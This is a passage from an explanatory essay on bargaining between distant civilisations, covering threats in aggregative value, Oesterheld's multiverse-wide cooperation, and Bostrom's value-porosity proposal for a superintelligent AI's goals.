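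Suppose the aggregative agent owns 99 galaxies and thinks that one galaxy of suffering is as bad as 100 flourishing ones are good. If one galaxy ends up full of suffering and the other 98 flourish, the total is 98 − 100 = −2. Executed threats could leave the future "worse than nothing" in this way, as Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns.

The harm from threats therefore depends on how the agent combines good and bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a future in which executed threats use a small but meaningful share of all resources. That future could still achieve most of its potential if value has a cap, bad things count no more heavily than good ones, and the agent subtracts the bad from the good before applying the cap. If the agent caps good and bad separately, they think the future probably won't achieve most of its potential.

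A local agent that has made a threat gains nothing by carrying it out after the other side refuses its demand, so it has to commit itself in advance to be believed. Moorhouse and MacAskill think superintelligent AI could make contracts impossible to break, which would solve many trust problems. But a mechanism that forces an agent to keep its promises might also force it to carry out its threats.

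The reply limit gives the victim a little protection. People at home can see a probe launch but not what it does in a distant galaxy, so the local agent could bluff by sending one that doesn't work. A threat is convincing only if the victim can inspect the probe before it leaves, when there may still be time to stop it, so control over launches protects against threats as well as theft.

Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied threats in depth. There is little public writing on the subject, partly because researchers worry that spreading their work could make threats more likely. Moorhouse and MacAskill are also unsure whether groups with different values would agree on a legal system that reliably prevented threats. The gains from the 100-galaxy bargain are therefore uncertain until someone has shown how to prevent extortion.

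### Cooperating with strangers out of reach

All these bargains require the parties to meet before the craft leave. Oesterheld (2017) argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that two agents can sometimes cooperate even if neither can ever affect the other.

He begins with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike must each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating gives each of the other 19 people $2, while defecting gives the player $5. Each player is $5 better off defecting, whatever the others do. But each gets only $5 if everyone defects, compared with $38 if everyone cooperates.

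Since the players think alike, a player who decides to cooperate has reason to expect that others will too. Suppose a player would put each other player's chance of cooperating 20 percentage points higher if it cooperated than if it defected. By cooperating, it then expects an extra 19 × $2 × 0.2 = $7.60 from the others, which is more than the $5 it gives up. Cooperating breaks even when the increase is about 13 percentage points, or 2.5 in a million if there are a million other players.

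Oesterheld thinks that a very large universe puts us in a similar position. Such a universe probably contains many civilisations, and some will reason about such choices as we do but have different goals. He imagines an agent that cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. It can reduce suffering a bit more, which is worth 1 unit to it, or create a happy, artistic society worth 100 units to agents elsewhere. Elsewhere, an agent that loves art may have plenty of it and could easily relieve a lot of suffering. Both agents do better if each helps the other's goal.

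Whether this is a good reason to cooperate depends on how agents should make decisions. Causal decision theorists judge an action by its effects. They would normally keep their resources, since helping strangers in an unreachable region can't cause those strangers to do anything. Evidential decision theorists also consider what the action indicates about the rest of the world, including what similar agents are likely to do. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) adds that functional decision theory and some variants of causal decision theory also take this kind of evidence into account.

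The case for cooperating is strongest when the other players are exact copies in identical situations, because it is hard to see how they could choose differently. It is much weaker for aliens with different bodies, histories and goals. A vast number of aliens could make up for a weak correlation between their choices and the agent's, but nobody has measured that correlation, and the agent would also have to guess what the aliens value. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) adds that cooperating with a causal decision theorist in such a case would be foolish, since the favour wouldn't be returned.

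Settlers from the same home have an easier way to cooperate. *Anthropic decision theory* observes that a common ancestor would want all its descendants to be able to cooperate, and that agents can get the same result by binding themselves in advance. Before departure, two crews with different goals could agree that each will set aside some resources for the other's goals. If both could reliably bind themselves, they could keep the agreement after losing contact without having to settle the dispute about decision theory.

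A purely local agent still has nothing to gain from strangers who can't affect its home. Oesterheld gives the example of the Namuhs, an imaginary species in an unreachable part of the universe who think carefully about decision theory but care only about other Namuhs. Nothing anyone does here can benefit them, so they have no reason to do anything for us in return. An agent that cares only about the Milky Way is in the same position. It gains nothing if distant strangers fill a billion other galaxies with things it would like to have at home.

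A local agent may still gain from strangers who can reach it. Oesterheld argues that such cooperation doesn't require the same two parties to help each other. We might help agents who can never repay us because this is evidence that others, whom we can never repay, will help us. An older civilisation could send craft to our galaxy even if we were beyond its reply limit. If its choice were correlated with ours, even a local agent might have a reason to help settlers beyond its own limit. That reason would weaken with the correlation, and the benefit would still have to arrive at home.

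Two agents with steady returns and incompatible goals have nothing to gain either. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a queen wants paperclips, a king in another universe wants staples, and each has 100 tons of steel. Every ton that one ruler uses to make the other's product leaves one ton less for their own. Distance makes no difference, as with the two gods in the table.

Research on this idea has continued, but the field remains small. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists work as recent as 2025, but says the subject is not currently one of the organisation's research priorities.

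### Building an agent that strangers can satisfy cheaply

In a 2014 draft on value porosity, Bostrom suggests giving a superintelligent AI a goal that makes it easy to trade with, as a fallback in case programmers can't give it good human values. An AI that cared only about paperclips it had made itself might have no use for anything alien civilisations could offer, so Bostrom would add a second goal that many of them could help to satisfy using almost none of their resources.

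The "cookies" described earlier, small data files that the AI wants to exist, are meant for this kind of trade. Distant superintelligences could each make one using few resources, in return for some influence over how the AI used its own galaxies. They would not need to send any message, but each side would have to work out what the other wanted and expect it to keep the bargain.

Bostrom calls such a goal porous because, like a sponge, it covers a large volume but leaves most of the space free for other uses. It gives the AI a reason to trade with these superintelligences, which a purely local goal would not. A distant civilisation could also advance it without the enormous resources needed to make much difference to an aggregative goal.

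Leaving out a tiny extra term, his formula for the AI's score is

U = U₁ × (1 + γU₂),

as long as U₁ isn't negative. U₁ is the AI's original goal, such as the number of paperclips. U₂ is the fraction of independently created alien AIs that make a cookie, and γ sets how much the AI cares about cookies.

Suppose the AI controls 10¹¹ galaxies, its original score is proportional to the number it keeps, and γ is 0.1. If persuading another 1% of alien AIs to make cookies raises U₂ from 0 to 0.01, the score rises by a tenth of a percent, so the AI should be willing to give up about 100 million galaxies for that. Bostrom's draft gives a figure of a billion, but this doesn't follow from his formula.

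He then assumes that the alien AIs capture only 1% of the gains, that only 1% of those AIs have any human-friendly values, and that these values have only 1% of the influence within that group. With the corrected figure, about 100 galaxies would still be used to benefit humans, compared with the thousand in his draft. Because the AI would be at Earth, it could help particular people there whom the aliens knew nothing about.

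The scheme works only if distant superintelligences can guess the recipe for the cookie. Bostrom wants the recipe to be hard for a civilisation like ours to discover but easy for a superintelligence, which would have the resources to make a septillion different files. He also wants a file that nobody would make for other reasons, since our AI could otherwise get its cookies without giving anything in return. He therefore suggests counting only cookies made specifically to trade with our AI, but programmers would have to define that condition precisely.

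Badly chosen rules could also encourage waste. If our AI counted every superintelligence equally, an alien AI could gain influence by copying itself, and competition might use up all the gains. Counting only independently created AIs would reduce this problem, but an alien AI would then have a reason to prevent others from being created. If too many alien AIs competed for influence over ours, each one's share might be worth very little. Bostrom would therefore limit our AI's concern to its nearest counterparts.

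The proposal also depends on alien superintelligences existing, caring about what happens here, and cooperating with agents they will never meet. Bostrom calls it a second-best option and says that many details are missing.
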